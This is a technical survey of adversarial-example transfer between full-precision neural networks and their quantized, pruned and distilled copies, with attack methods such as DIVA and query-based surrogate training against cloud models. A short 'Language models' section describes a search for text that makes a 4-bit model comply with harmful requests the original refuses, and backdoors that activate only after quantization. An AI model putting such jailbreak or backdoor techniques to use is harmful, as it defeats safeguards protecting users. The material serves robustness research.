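Quantization shift is one of two explanations that Bernhard and colleagues offer for the loss in transfer. Rounding can put the clean and altered values of an activation, such as 0.30 and 0.36, in the same bucket, which erases the attack's effect. Rounding the weights can cancel an effect in a similar way.

Rounding can also enlarge a change, as in the move to 0.38, and the two effects tend to balance. Suppose activations are spread evenly over buckets 0.25 wide and an attack raises each of them by 0.06. About 24% of them cross an edge and rise by 0.25 after rounding, so the average rise is still 0.06. If 1,000 such activations feed into the next layer with equal weights, their total rises by 60 without rounding and by about 57 to 63 with it. Shift should therefore seriously weaken an attack only when the attack relies on a few activations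 or when most values sit far below the next edge, for example when they crowd near zero at the bottom of the lowest bucket.

The other explanation is gradient misalignment, where the surrogate's gradient points in a different direction from the target's. On CIFAR-10, the team measured cosines close to zero between the gradients of networks with different bit widths, and the lowest values involved the 1-bit network. *David and Goliath* (2024) reports a gradient cosine of 0 on two datasets even between 32-bit networks and their 16-bit versions, whose rounding is very fine.

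Low cosines between gradients are weak evidence that rounding is responsible, since Liu's team found cosines near zero between full-precision ImageNet networks even though adversarial examples transferred easily between them. Bernhard's team also trained every network separately, so the gradients would have differed even without quantization. The missing control is a second 32-bit network trained from a different random start.

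Ravikumar and colleagues ran that control for other purposes. They trained ten full-precision copies of each design on CIFAR-10, attacked them using PGD with a budget of 8/255, and counted how many of the examples that fooled one copy also fooled another.

| Design | Trained with SGD | Trained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89.9% | 98.2% |
| VGG-11 | 58.6% | 51.8% |
| VGG-11 with batch normalization | 83.0% | 49.1% |

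Bernhard's networks most resemble the last design, a plain stack of convolutional layers with batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network. Bernhard's team also used Adam, which, like SGD, is a standard way of updating weights during training. With that design and Adam, transfer between two full-precision copies was only 49.1%. Iterative FGSM made Bernhard's 4-bit network lose 70% of its correct answers and the 2-bit network 63%. The networks and attack settings differ, so the figures can't be compared exactly, but they give no reason to think that rounding to 2 or 4 bits hindered transfer beyond what retraining does. The 1-bit network lost only 19% of its correct answers, so quantization probably did hinder transfer there.

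Ravikumar and colleagues also tested quantized weights and activations, and found that the effect on transfer varied too much with the dataset and design for them to make a general recommendation. But quantizing the input image to 1 or 2 bits per color clearly reduced transfer. At 1 bit, a color value is either low or high, and a change of 8 levels out of 255 rarely moves it from one to the other.

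### Two-bit surrogates

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied the same question on ImageNet in *Quantization Aware Attack*. They used the momentum attack with a budget of 16/255, and tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 at six bit widths. The table gives success rates against ResNet-18 targets.

| Surrogate | 32-bit | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
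| ResNet-18, 32-bit | 100% | 99.0% | 90.3% | 88.4% | 88.3% | 85.4% | 91.9% |
| ResNet-18, 2-bit | 91.8% | 92.1% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100% | 97.1% |
| ResNet-34, 32-bit | 89.7% | 88.3% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 83.8% | 80.6% | 85.7% |
| ResNet-34, 2-bit | 91.9% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 94.1% | 95.3% | 93.5% |

When the surrogate and target shared a design, a mismatch in bit width lowered the attack's success rate by up to 15 points on ResNet-18 and up to 23 on ResNet-34, which is consistent with the direction of Bernhard's result. When the designs differed, the 2-bit ResNet-34 was a better surrogate than the 32-bit one against every version of ResNet-18, including the 32-bit version. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ResNet-34 as the target, using 2 bits instead of 32 raised the average success rate less, from 79.2% to 83.0%, and slightly lowered it against the 32-bit ResNet-34. Yang and colleagues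 conclude that an attacker who knows neither the target's design nor its bit width should use a 2-bit surrogate.

The results for the ResNet-34 targets don't match what quantization shift predicts. Examples from the 32-bit ResNet-34 fooled its 8-bit version 99.2% of the time, its 5-bit version 78.8% and its 2-bit version 76.7%. Nearly all of the drop comes between 8 and 5 bits. If coarse rounding erased the perturbation, most of it should come between 5 bits, with 32 levels, and 2 bits, with four. Examples from the 2-bit version fooled the 5-bit version 98.1% of the time, so the networks fall into two groups, one at 32 and 8 bits and the other at 5 bits and below. Fine-tuning the networks in each group from a common network could produce this pattern, as could a difference in training recipe.

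A 2-bit network may be a good surrogate because its loss surface is smoother, as with the simpler surrogates in the study by Demontis and colleagues. Where the surface is flat, small differences between the surrogate's surface and the target's matter less. Yang and colleagues measured how far the loss could fall when they moved an adversarial image very slightly. Their sharpness score was 146 for the 32-bit ResNet-34 and 61 for the 2-bit one.

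### The Quantization Aware Attack

Yang's team then built a surrogate that works at two precisions, in three steps:

1. Take a trained network with 2-bit weights and activations.
2. Fine-tune it for one pass through the training data. The weights stay at 2 bits, and the activations alternate from batch to batch between 2 bits and full precision.
3. Run an ordinary attack on it, alternating the activations in the same way at every step.

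A perturbation that depends on one bucket edge works in only half of the steps, so the attack must find one that raises the loss at both precisions. The weights stay at 2 bits because batch normalization stores a mean and a variance for each channel. These statistics differ greatly between 2-bit and 32-bit weights, so one stored set can't work for both. Activations are rounded after batch normalization, so switching their precision doesn't cause this conflict. A version for post-training quantization skips the fine-tuning and switches weights and activations together, but it helps less.

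| Test | Ordinary surrogate | Quantization Aware Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 7 standard full-precision targets | 58.2% | 79.1% |
| ImageNet, 5 adversarially trained targets | 23.3% | 34.6% |
| ImageNet, 9 quantized targets | 81.9% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 11 quantized targets | 42.5% | 81.4% |

The ImageNet rows use ResNet-34 and the momentum attack at 16/255, and the CIFAR-10 row uses ResNet-56 and PGD at 8/255. With a stronger attack that also transforms the image at each step, the gain on the standard targets is smaller, about 5 points (88.9% to 93.5%). Yang's method was about as successful as LGV, which stores many versions of its surrogate, but needed only a tenth of the training and a fortieth of the storage.

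On the seven standard targets, a plain 2-bit surrogate accounts for 7 of the 21 points gained. Fine-tuning it and attacking with the activations fixed at 2 bits adds 6, and alternating during the attack adds the last 8. Smoothness can explain the first 7 points but hardly the other 14, because the fine-tuned ResNet-34 scored 59 for sharpness, nearly the same as the plain 2-bit one. Better gradient alignment explains even less. The average cosine with the targets' gradients rose from 0.118 for the 32-bit surrogate to 0.125, which would shorten the distance to a flat boundary by only 6%. The alternation probably works like a small ensemble, by discarding whatever fools only one version.

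Yang and colleagues also show that their attack changes the internal activations of low-bit targets more than an attack from a full-precision surrogate does, and they interpret this as a sign that their attack reduces the effect of quantization shift. But a perturbation that points in a better direction would also change the activations more, so the measurement can't distinguish between the two causes.

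### How much the two studies disagree

Yang's team also attacked CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, nearly the same budget as Bernhard's, and got similar results. With an ordinary ResNet-20 as surrogate, PGD fooled the 4-bit ResNet-20 on 73% of images and the 2-bit one on 62%. Bernhard's 4-bit and 2-bit networks misclassified 70% and 63% of the images they had classified correctly before the attack. Bernhard's team called such rates poor because the same attack succeeds almost every time on the surrogate. Yang's team had started from ImageNet results that were 10 to 25 points higher.

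Most of that difference probably comes from the dataset and the budget, which was twice as large on ImageNet, though no one has varied the two separately. The choice of attack matters less when the source and target networks share a design. Adding momentum to PGD raised success by 1 to 6 points on the ResNet-20 targets, but by 13 points on a 4-bit DenseNet, which has a different design from the source.

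When the source and target networks also differ in design, bit width has no consistent effect on transfer. On ImageNet, adversarial examples from ResNet-34 fooled ResNet-50 on 76.2% of images at full precision, 76.6% at 8 bits, 77.1% at 4 bits and 87.6% at 2 bits. Some of the 2-bit errors may be ordinary mistakes, since low-bit networks tend to be less accurate. In the CIFAR-10 tests, one design was easier to fool at 1 bit than at 8 bits (48% compared with 36%), and another was harder (47% compared with 59%).

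Neither study isolates the remaining factor, separate training. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) comes closest, by comparing networks rounded after training with networks trained with the rounding in place. Under twenty steps of PGD with a budget of 0.03, the full-precision network kept 3.2% accuracy, the version rounded after training kept 8.3%, and the version trained with rounding kept 52.6%. Rounding alone gave very little protection. The 52.6% could reflect real differences that arise in training, but it could also be gradient masking, since Bernhard's 2-bit and 4-bit networks kept only 6% under a similar attack. On 8-bit hardware, *Breaking TinyML* (2026) found that adversarial examples from its surrogates worked as well on the device as on full-precision models.

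For an attacker, it matters whether the target was rounded after training or retrained at low precision. A rounded network is close to the public original, at least at 8 bits. A retrained one behaves more like a separately trained network of the same design, and a low-bit or mixed-precision surrogate helps the attacker.

### Patches

An adversarial patch is a small, conspicuous square of strong colors that the attacker adds to an image. The attacker can change each pixel inside it by any amount, so the patch should be less sensitive to rounding. With levels 0.25 apart, a patch that raises an activation from 0.30 to 0.90 still raises it by 0.75 after rounding.

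Guesmi and colleagues made adversarial patches on 32-bit networks and tested them at lower bit widths. On CIFAR-10, a 6-by-6-pixel patch (3.5% of the image) made on ResNet-20 fooled ResNet-56 on 84.2% of images at 32 bits and 75.2% at 2 bits. On VGG-19, the rates were 78.8% and 70.2%. They base their main claim, that patches succeed more than 70% of the time even at 2 bits, on tests like these.

The ImageNet results are weaker. Against ResNet-34, the largest patch succeeded on 99.3% of images at 32 bits, 66.3% at 5 bits and 56.3% at 2 bits. Two transformers rounded to 8 bits after training were fooled 59% to 65% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% at full precision. Yang's faint perturbations still fooled the 2-bit ResNet-34 on 76.7% of images. The tests use different networks and attacks, but their results don't support the claim that patches survive quantization better than small changes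 spread over the whole image.

The kind of patch matters as much as the bit width. With 8-bit dynamic quantization, which sets the rounding scale while the network runs, the success rate of one patch attack on ResNet-56 fell only from 86.4% to 84.0%, while that of another on VGG-16 fell from 95.8% to 41.8%.

### Mixing bit widths as a defense

If examples transfer imperfectly between bit widths, a defender can run several versions of a network and compare their answers. Bernhard and colleagues combined their 32-bit network with the four fully quantized ones. The system answered only if at least four of the five agreed on CIFAR-10, or all five on SVHN, and it gave an answer for 87% of unaltered images on both datasets. Against iterative FGSM examples from the 32-bit network, it rejected or correctly classified 89% on SVHN but only 44% on CIFAR-10. The other 56% on CIFAR-10 fooled at least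 four networks, which suggests that many examples transferred well. The team notes that the defense is useless against an attacker who knows how it works.

Guesmi and colleagues train one network on patched images while randomly changing its bit width and adding noise to the gradients. On CIFAR-10, patches of a kind not used in training fooled this network on 21% to 30% of images, depending on the bit width, compared with 65% to 77% for ordinary training on patches. Because the method disrupts the gradients that an attacker would follow, a decision-based attack would help show how much of the improvement is real.

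### Language models

There is little evidence on language models. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, looked for a single piece of text that, when added to harmful requests, would make the 4-bit version of a small model, Qwen3-4B, comply while the 16-bit original refused. Because they rounded only the weights, they could compute ordinary gradients through a copy with the same rounded weights. On 426 requests held out of the search, the added text widened the gap in compliance between the two versions from 8.2 to 13.6 percentage points, mostly because the original refused more often. The 4-bit version's compliance rose by only 2 points.

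That experiment was a search for text on which the two versions behave differently, so it doesn't show how often an attack built on the original also works on the 4-bit copy. It also left the model itself unaltered, whereas Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, planted backdoors in a model's weights so that harmful behavior would appear only after quantization.

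## Pruned networks, and inputs that fool only the compressed copy

To prune a network, a developer usually removes its smallest weights, then trains it a little longer to recover accuracy. The pruned copy starts from the trained original, so it should keep many of the original's weaknesses. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) tested how far this holds for pruned and quantized networks in *To Compress or Not to Compress*.

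### Three scenarios

Zhao's team considered three kinds of attack on a company that ships compressed copies of one network:

- **Direct:** the attacker buys a device, extracts the compressed network and attacks it with its own gradients.
- **Full to compressed:** the attacker finds the public original and uses it as a surrogate for the copy on the device.
- **Compressed to full:** the attacker uses the copy from a cheap device as a surrogate for the hidden original, and then perhaps for the company's other products.

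As an example of the last case, the team imagines an intelligence agency that buys a consumer security camera to learn how to defeat government equipment based on the same network.

They tested LeNet5, which has 431,000 weights and classifies 99.36% of MNIST digits correctly, and CifarNet, which has 1.3 million weights and reaches 85.93% on CIFAR-10. They retrained each compressed version for at least 300 passes through the data. One of their attacks was DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary and therefore transfers poorly. Only 7% of DeepFool's examples transferred between two uncompressed LeNet5 networks with different random starting weights, and 60% transferred between two such CifarNet networks. They chose such attacks to find a lower limit on transfer.

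With light pruning, adversarial examples transferred in both directions between the original and pruned networks. Examples from the original were slightly less effective near the point where further pruning would start to reduce accuracy. Examples from extremely sparse networks no longer fooled the original, but those networks had lost too much accuracy to be worth deploying. The paper's conclusion that attacks from heavily pruned networks work well on the original contradicts its results section.

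Quantization made little difference above 8 bits. At 4 bits, transfer became slightly harder in most tests. Zhao and colleagues used fixed-point numbers, which reserve some bits for the whole part and the rest for the fraction. They attribute the protection to having fewer bits for the whole part, which caps large weights and activations. But going from 8 to 4 bits cut the whole part from 2 bits to 1 and the fraction from 6 to 3, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

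In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) tested the full-to-compressed case on larger CIFAR-10 networks. They pruned up to half of the convolutional filters (groups of weights that each respond to one pattern) and retrained after each round. The table gives the pruned copies' accuracy on adversarial examples made on the unpruned network. A universal perturbation is a single change that the attacker adds to every image.

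| Network | PGD, unpruned | PGD, 30% pruned | PGD, 50% pruned | Universal, unpruned | Universal, 30% pruned | Universal, 50% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 7.4% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 58.8% | 60.1% | 59.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.1% | 6.8% | 7.1% | 10.2% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.8% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 15.6% | 14.9% | 11.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.7% | 7.3% | 7.6% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 48.8% |

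Pruning hardly changed the results, and where PGD's success did differ, it was often slightly higher on the pruned copy. There were a few exceptions when filters were chosen by another rule. MobileNet and DenseNet-121 kept about 18% accuracy under PGD after losing 10% of their filters, but less than 7% after losing 20% or more. Since heavier pruning removed the protection, it was probably specific to those copies.

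### Half the weights of an EEG decoder

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, measured the loss in transfer more precisely. They studied decoders that use EEG, electrical signals recorded from the scalp, to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. The recordings came from nine people and used 22 electrodes. They trained two small convolutional networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, from three random starts each, then made pruned and 8-bit copies and attacked all of them with PGD.

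Their main measure, transfer efficiency (TE), compares the accuracy that the target loses to a transferred attack with the accuracy that it loses to a direct one:

$$\text{TE} = \frac{a - a_{\text{other}}}{a - a_{\text{own}}} .$$

Here $a$ is the target's accuracy on unaltered signals, $a_{\text{other}}$ its accuracy on examples made with another model, and $a_{\text{own}}$ its accuracy on examples made with its own gradients. A transfer efficiency of 1 means the transferred attack lowers accuracy as much as the direct one. The table gives the results for EEGNet with an L-infinity budget of 0.005 on standardized signals.

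| Version | Clean accuracy | Under direct PGD | TE, original to copy | TE, copy to original | Gradient cosine with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit original | 57.39% | 22.83% | – | – | – |
| Half the weights pruned | 58.38% | 23.60% | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.921 |
| 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.42% | 22.57% | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| 8-bit, trained with rounding | 57.45% | 22.52% | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

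Pruning half the weights gave almost no protection against a direct attack, but it did weaken transfer. A direct attack lowers the pruned network's accuracy by 34.8 points, and a transferred attack lowers it by about 33.5 (a transfer efficiency of 0.963). The transfer loss is 1.3 points in that direction and 2.5 in the other, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for the copy rounded after training. The pruned copy's loss appeared in all nine people, for both network designs and in both directions, but it is too small to be a defense.

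ShallowConvNet showed the same pattern, with transfer efficiencies of 0.897 and 0.904 for the pruned copy and 0.979 and 0.996 for the copy rounded after training. An EEGNet with 70% of its weights pruned kept 24.01% accuracy under direct PGD, more than any version in the table, but its accuracy on unaltered signals was only 25.96%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four movements.

Pruning also changed the direction of the gradients. The original and pruned EEGNets' gradients had the same sign on 86.1% of input values, compared with 98.6% for the original and the copy rounded after training. If the disagreements were spread evenly over large and small slopes, a single sign step computed on the original would raise the pruned copy's loss by only 72% as much as a step computed on the pruned copy itself. The actual transfer efficiency was much higher, at 0.963. This is probably because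 most of the signs that flip belong to slopes near zero, and many inputs are misclassified with less than the full step.

Rehman and Shafique don't claim that the change in gradients causes the weaker transfer, although the two occur together when different kinds of compression are compared. Among people whose decoders had the same compression, a lower cosine did not consistently go with a lower transfer efficiency, but nine people may be too few to show such a relationship.

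The high cosines suggest that how closely two networks' gradients align depends more on whether they come from the same trained network than on bit width. Bernhard's separately trained networks had gradient cosines near zero, while these copies of a trained network had cosines above 0.9. The comparison is loose because one study used photographs and the other used brain signals.

The attacks on 8-bit networks used simulated rounding, which lets the attacker compute gradients. To check the simulation, Rehman and Shafique ran the copies they had rounded after training on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded devices. The device and the simulation gave the same answer for 95% to 98% of inputs, with or without an attack. The device kept some calculations at 32 bits, and the check covered only one of the three random starts and no pruned networks. The attacks changed the digital signal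 after preprocessing, so they don't show that someone could fool a decoder by interfering with the electrodes.

### Pruning during training

Universal perturbations suit attacks on small devices because the attacker can compute one in advance and add it to any input the device receives. In *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) made them for compressed versions of ResNet-18, changing each color value by at most 10 levels.

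One experiment compared two ways of pruning. Post-training pruning removed the least active 30% of neurons from one part of the trained network. Soft filter pruning set the weakest 10% of filters to zero after each pass through the data during training, then let them grow back in the next pass. Perturbations from the networks pruned after training fooled the original network about as well as perturbations made on the original itself. Those from the network pruned during training were only about half as effective.

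Matachana and colleagues conclude that pruning during training makes a network learn different features. As in Bernhard's study, separate training may explain part of the difference, because only the networks pruned after training started from the finished original. On SVHN, the versions that shared least with the other networks had also trained on blended or partly blanked-out images, unlike the original.

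The quantized CIFAR-10 networks showed signs of gradient masking. Their own universal perturbations caused error rates of 54% to 63%, while perturbations from the original network and from the networks pruned after training caused at least 67%. On SVHN, quantization made little difference.

The team suggests that a company deploy differently compressed versions on its devices, so that one perturbation can't fool them all. This should work best if the versions come from separate training runs, since versions pruned after training shared most of their weaknesses with the original. Another approach is to design the pruning to block transfer. *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning* (2022) produced copies that resisted adversarial examples from the uncompressed network, though not attacks made directly on them.

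Attackers can use pruning too. *RaPA* (2025) found that perturbations tend to depend on a small subset of the surrogate's weights, which other models may not share. It randomly prunes the surrogate while building a targeted attack, so the perturbation can't rely on any particular weights.

### A few sensitive directions

A 2023 review by Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, found conflicting results on whether pruning and quantization each make a network easier or harder to attack directly. The two studies that reported a benefit from pruning alone retrained their networks afterward, and neither tested them against PGD.

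Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, give a reason to expect compressibility to reduce robustness. A layer is easy to compress when a few neurons or directions account for most of its output, and those neurons or directions can become very sensitive to perturbations. Suppose a layer scales its input by a factor of 1 in each of four perpendicular directions. A perturbation of length 0.1 still has length 0.1 after the layer. The squares of the four factors sum to 4. If the layer keeps that sum but acts in only one direction, the factor there is 2, and a perturbation of length 0.1 in that direction grows to 0.2.

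For a layer with weight matrix $W$ and $h$ neurons, the team proved that

$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\|W\|_F .$$

The left side is the largest stretching factor, and $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared factors. The layer has $k$ dominant directions, $\epsilon$ is the share of the total stretching outside them, and $\beta$ measures how unequal the stretching is among them. This $\epsilon$ is not a perturbation budget. The limit rises when the stretching is concentrated in fewer directions or is less equal among them.

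The evidence for harm comes from experiments, because a higher upper limit doesn't prove that a network is more vulnerable. Barsbey's team trained networks to be more compressible and found that they lost accuracy under attack. The loss appeared in fully connected networks, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and it persisted under adversarial training.

The theory also helps explain universal perturbations, since a layer's dominant directions are the same for every image. Making networks more compressible left them more vulnerable to universal perturbations, while scaling up all the weights made them more vulnerable only to perturbations made for individual images.

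Pruning the weak directions leaves the dominant ones in place, so the copy should have the same weaknesses as the original, as it did in the tests by Vora and colleagues. The theorem covers whole neurons and directions, so it applies less directly to the EEG decoders, where Rehman and Shafique pruned individual weights. To reduce the harm, Barsbey and colleagues recommend limiting how unequal the dominant filters become and pruning each layer according to how sensitive it is to pruning. They also suggest combining moderate pruning with quantization or distillation.

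### What a student inherits

Distillation passes on some of the teacher's weaknesses even though the student never sees the teacher's weights. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained ResNet-18 students to imitate a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and an independent ResNet-18 for comparison. Iterative FGSM images that fooled the teacher also fooled the independent network 44.2% of the time and the distilled students 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the distillation method.

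Imitation therefore added 4 to 8 points to a transfer rate that was already high. To check that distillation hadn't just made students easier to fool in general, the team attacked the students of a VGG-19 teacher with images made on an unrelated ResNet-18. The distilled and independent students did about equally badly. Distillation also didn't increase transfer from a vision transformer to a convolutional student, so the student's design limits what it inherits.

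Ojha and colleagues suggest that the teacher's probabilities help the student reproduce the decision boundary by showing how close each image is to it. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found a related pattern in distillation meant to pass on robustness, where students became more robust when more of their own adversarial examples also fooled the teacher.

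A distilled student model can also serve as a surrogate for crafting adversarial examples. In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) distilled a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161 into one small network. Adversarial examples made with this network fooled GoogLeNet about as often as those made with an ensemble, and took as little as a sixth of the time to make.

Small language models can differ considerably from large ones of the same family. In *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models*, Rai, Pal and Awekar (2024) compared BERT-large with five smaller BERT models on question answering. BERT-large and each smaller model both missed only 22% to 53% of the questions that at least one of the two missed.

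They also attacked the models by replacing words in film reviews with substitutes generated by BERT-base. Accuracy fell from 94% to 56% for BERT-large and from 85% to 11% for the smallest model. The attack uses the target model's outputs to choose which words to replace, so these figures measure the models' vulnerability more than transfer.

### Fooling the copy but not the original

*A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) introduced DIVA, an attack that uses the differences between a model and its compressed copy to make the copy err while the original still gives the right answer. DIVA changes only the input, unlike the planted backdoors in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), which appear after pruning or quantization. Compression can also cause errors without an attacker. In *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a pruned intrusion detector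 misclassified ordinary network traffic.

Hao's team first compared three ImageNet networks with their 8-bit copies on 30,000 unaltered photographs. ResNet-50 classified 72.1% correctly and its copy 70.1%, a difference of only 2 points. But the copy got 1,510 photographs wrong that the original got right, and got 925 right that the original got wrong. Together these made up 8.1% of the photographs, the highest share among the three networks. The lowest was 6.3%.

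DIVA searches for more such disagreements by maximizing

$$L_{\text{DIVA}} = p_{\text{original}}(y) - c \cdot p_{\text{copy}}(y) ,$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that each model gives the correct label and $c$ is usually 1. This keeps the original's loss low while raising the copy's. In the team's example, the original gave a photograph of a pineapple a probability of 100.0% for "pineapple" and the copy gave it 98.5%, a difference of 0.015. After the attack, the original still gave "pineapple" 76.1%. The copy gave "cairn", a pile of stones, 79.2%, which leaves at most 20.8% for "pineapple", so the difference rose to at least 0.55.

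DIVA takes its steps with PGD. At the start, the two models' slopes nearly cancel, but PGD moves every color value by the same amount however small the remaining slope is. This probably helps DIVA use slight differences between the models.

The tests limited perturbations to 8/255, ran each attack for 20 steps, and used only photographs that all the relevant models classified correctly. An attack counted as successful only if it fooled the 8-bit copy while the original model still classified the image correctly.

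| Attack | Models the attacker has | Success on the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | the copy | 30.2%–50.9% |
| DIVA, full access | the original and the copy | 92.3%–97.0% |
| DIVA, partial access | the copy | 71.1%–96.2% |
| DIVA, no access | neither | 30.3%–77.2% |

DIVA fooled the copies nearly as often as PGD did, even though DIVA also had to leave the original correct and PGD ignored it. With full access, DIVA fooled them on 95.1% to 97.0% of photographs, compared with 98.4% to 98.7% for PGD.

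About 59% of the PGD examples that fooled the 8-bit copy of ResNet-50 also fooled the original. PGD fooled the copy 98.7% of the time, and it left the original correct on 40.8% of photographs. Yang's team found rates near 99% in the opposite direction, from 32-bit to 8-bit versions of the same design, but with twice the budget. Hao's copies also had extra training with the rounding in place, so 8-bit copies don't always closely match their originals.

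With partial access, the attacker uses distillation to train a 32-bit surrogate that imitates the copy. With no access, the attacker also builds an 8-bit surrogate. The attacker's 12,811 images did not overlap with the data used to fine-tune the originals, but the originals started from public ImageNet weights, and so did the surrogates where possible. The results therefore apply best to an attacker who guesses which public model the company started from.

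DIVA worked at least as well on pruned networks, with a success rate of at least 97.8%. On a network that recognizes the faces of 150 people, it succeeded on 98% of images, although the original and the 8-bit copy had accuracies of 99.4% and 99.0%. In one example, the copy identified Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence, while the original still recognized Cage with 93.4% confidence.

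Adversarial training helped defend against DIVA. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and its 8-bit copy, the attack succeeded on 12.8% of images with $c=5$ and on about 21% with $c=1.5$, the most effective value. Hao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leaves less room between the two models' decision boundaries.

An attacker may not need gradients to find inputs on which a model and its compressed copy disagree. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents DFLARE, a testing tool for developers that uses only the two models' output probabilities. It repeatedly blurs an image, adds noise or changes pixels, and keeps changes that widen the gap between the models' top probabilities or produce new outputs.

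DFLARE searches for inputs that a network and its compressed copy classify differently. It found one from every starting image on 21 pairs of networks, including pruned, quantized and distilled copies. Each search took about 25 queries on average, counting a query to both models as one. DFLARE doesn't limit how much the image changes, and it accepts any disagreement, even if the original network is the one that's wrong. Ordinary attacks on three MNIST networks caused a disagreement on an average of only 18.6 out of 10,000 adversarial examples.

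These inputs are a problem for companies that investigate errors on the original model. Facebook's models run on more than 2,000 kinds of chip, and a company may keep thousands of compressed versions to cover such a range. Hao's team says that operators therefore usually validate and debug only the original. If a phone misidentifies a face and an engineer checks the image on the original, the original identifies it correctly, so the engineer may conclude that nothing is wrong with the image. To find the fault, the engineer has to run the image on the compressed version that the phone uses. Flagging every disagreement between the two models would catch successful DIVA images, but on the ImageNet networks it would also flag at least 6% to 8% of ordinary photographs.

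## Surrogates trained on the target's own answers: cloud services and microcontrollers

Attackers who can download the uncompressed original of a compressed network already have a good surrogate. Otherwise, they can query the target and train a surrogate on the labels it returns. Papernot and colleagues first demonstrated this against remotely hosted models, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*.

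### Choosing what to ask

Training a network normally takes tens of thousands of labeled examples, and here every label costs a query. Papernot's attacker starts with about 100 inputs and uses the surrogate to choose the rest:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. Query the target for the label of each input.
3. Train a surrogate on these labels.
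4. Make a new input from each existing one, by moving every pixel a small step in the direction in which the surrogate's score for that label changes fastest.
5. Add the new inputs to the set and return to step 2.

If $S_\rho$ is the set after $\rho$ rounds, the next one is

$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \left\{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(J_F(x)[O(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho\right\}.$$

Here $O(x)$ is the target's label, $J_F(x)[O(x)]$ contains the slopes of the surrogate's score for that label, and $\lambda$ is the step size, usually 0.1. Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.5, 0.3), and the target labels it "7". If the surrogate's slopes for "7" are 2 and −0.4, the new input is (0.6, 0.2). When the team chose new inputs with random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

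The set doubles every round, so 100 inputs become 6,400 after six rounds. To slow this growth, the attacker can stop doubling after a few rounds and extend only 400 randomly chosen inputs each time. Ten rounds then take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

Reversing the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds also helps, and raised a neural surrogate's agreement with a neural target from 78% to 89%. The team suggests this is because steps in a constant direction eventually push pixels out of their valid range. Another possible reason is that a positive step raises the surrogate's score for the label and so moves away from its decision boundary, while a negative step moves toward the boundary, where labels are more informative.

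The surrogate only has to place its boundaries roughly where the target does, which takes far fewer queries than copying the target exactly. Papernot and colleagues trained surrogates with over 100,000 parameters on 2,000 labels, whereas an earlier method they cite needed 108,200 label queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small network.

### MetaMind, Amazon and Google

MetaMind was an online service that trained networks on its customers' data. The team uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and the service trained a network with 94.97% accuracy that they could query for labels but not inspect. They trained one surrogate starting from 150 MNIST test digits and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, which would take 9,600 and 6,400 labels, the surrogates were only 81.2% and 67.0% accurate. FGSM examples made on them still fooled MetaMind's network 84.24%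 and 78.72% of the time.

The team then did the same with models trained by Amazon's and Google's services, discarding the probabilities that Amazon returned. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each model misclassified. The 2,000-query attack used both refinements.

| Queries | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
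|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These results are historical, and the targets were weak. Both models had about 92% accuracy on digits that a small convolutional network can classify with over 99% accuracy. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, so one of the surrogates was the same kind of model. The researchers also supplied the training data, so they were testing models the services had built from a standard dataset, not a product in use.

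The budget was also large, with FGSM changing each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full range, or about 77 levels. Against a convolutional network the team had trained, adversarial examples made with a surrogate of the same design succeeded only 22% of the time at a budget of 0.25, but 85% at 0.5.

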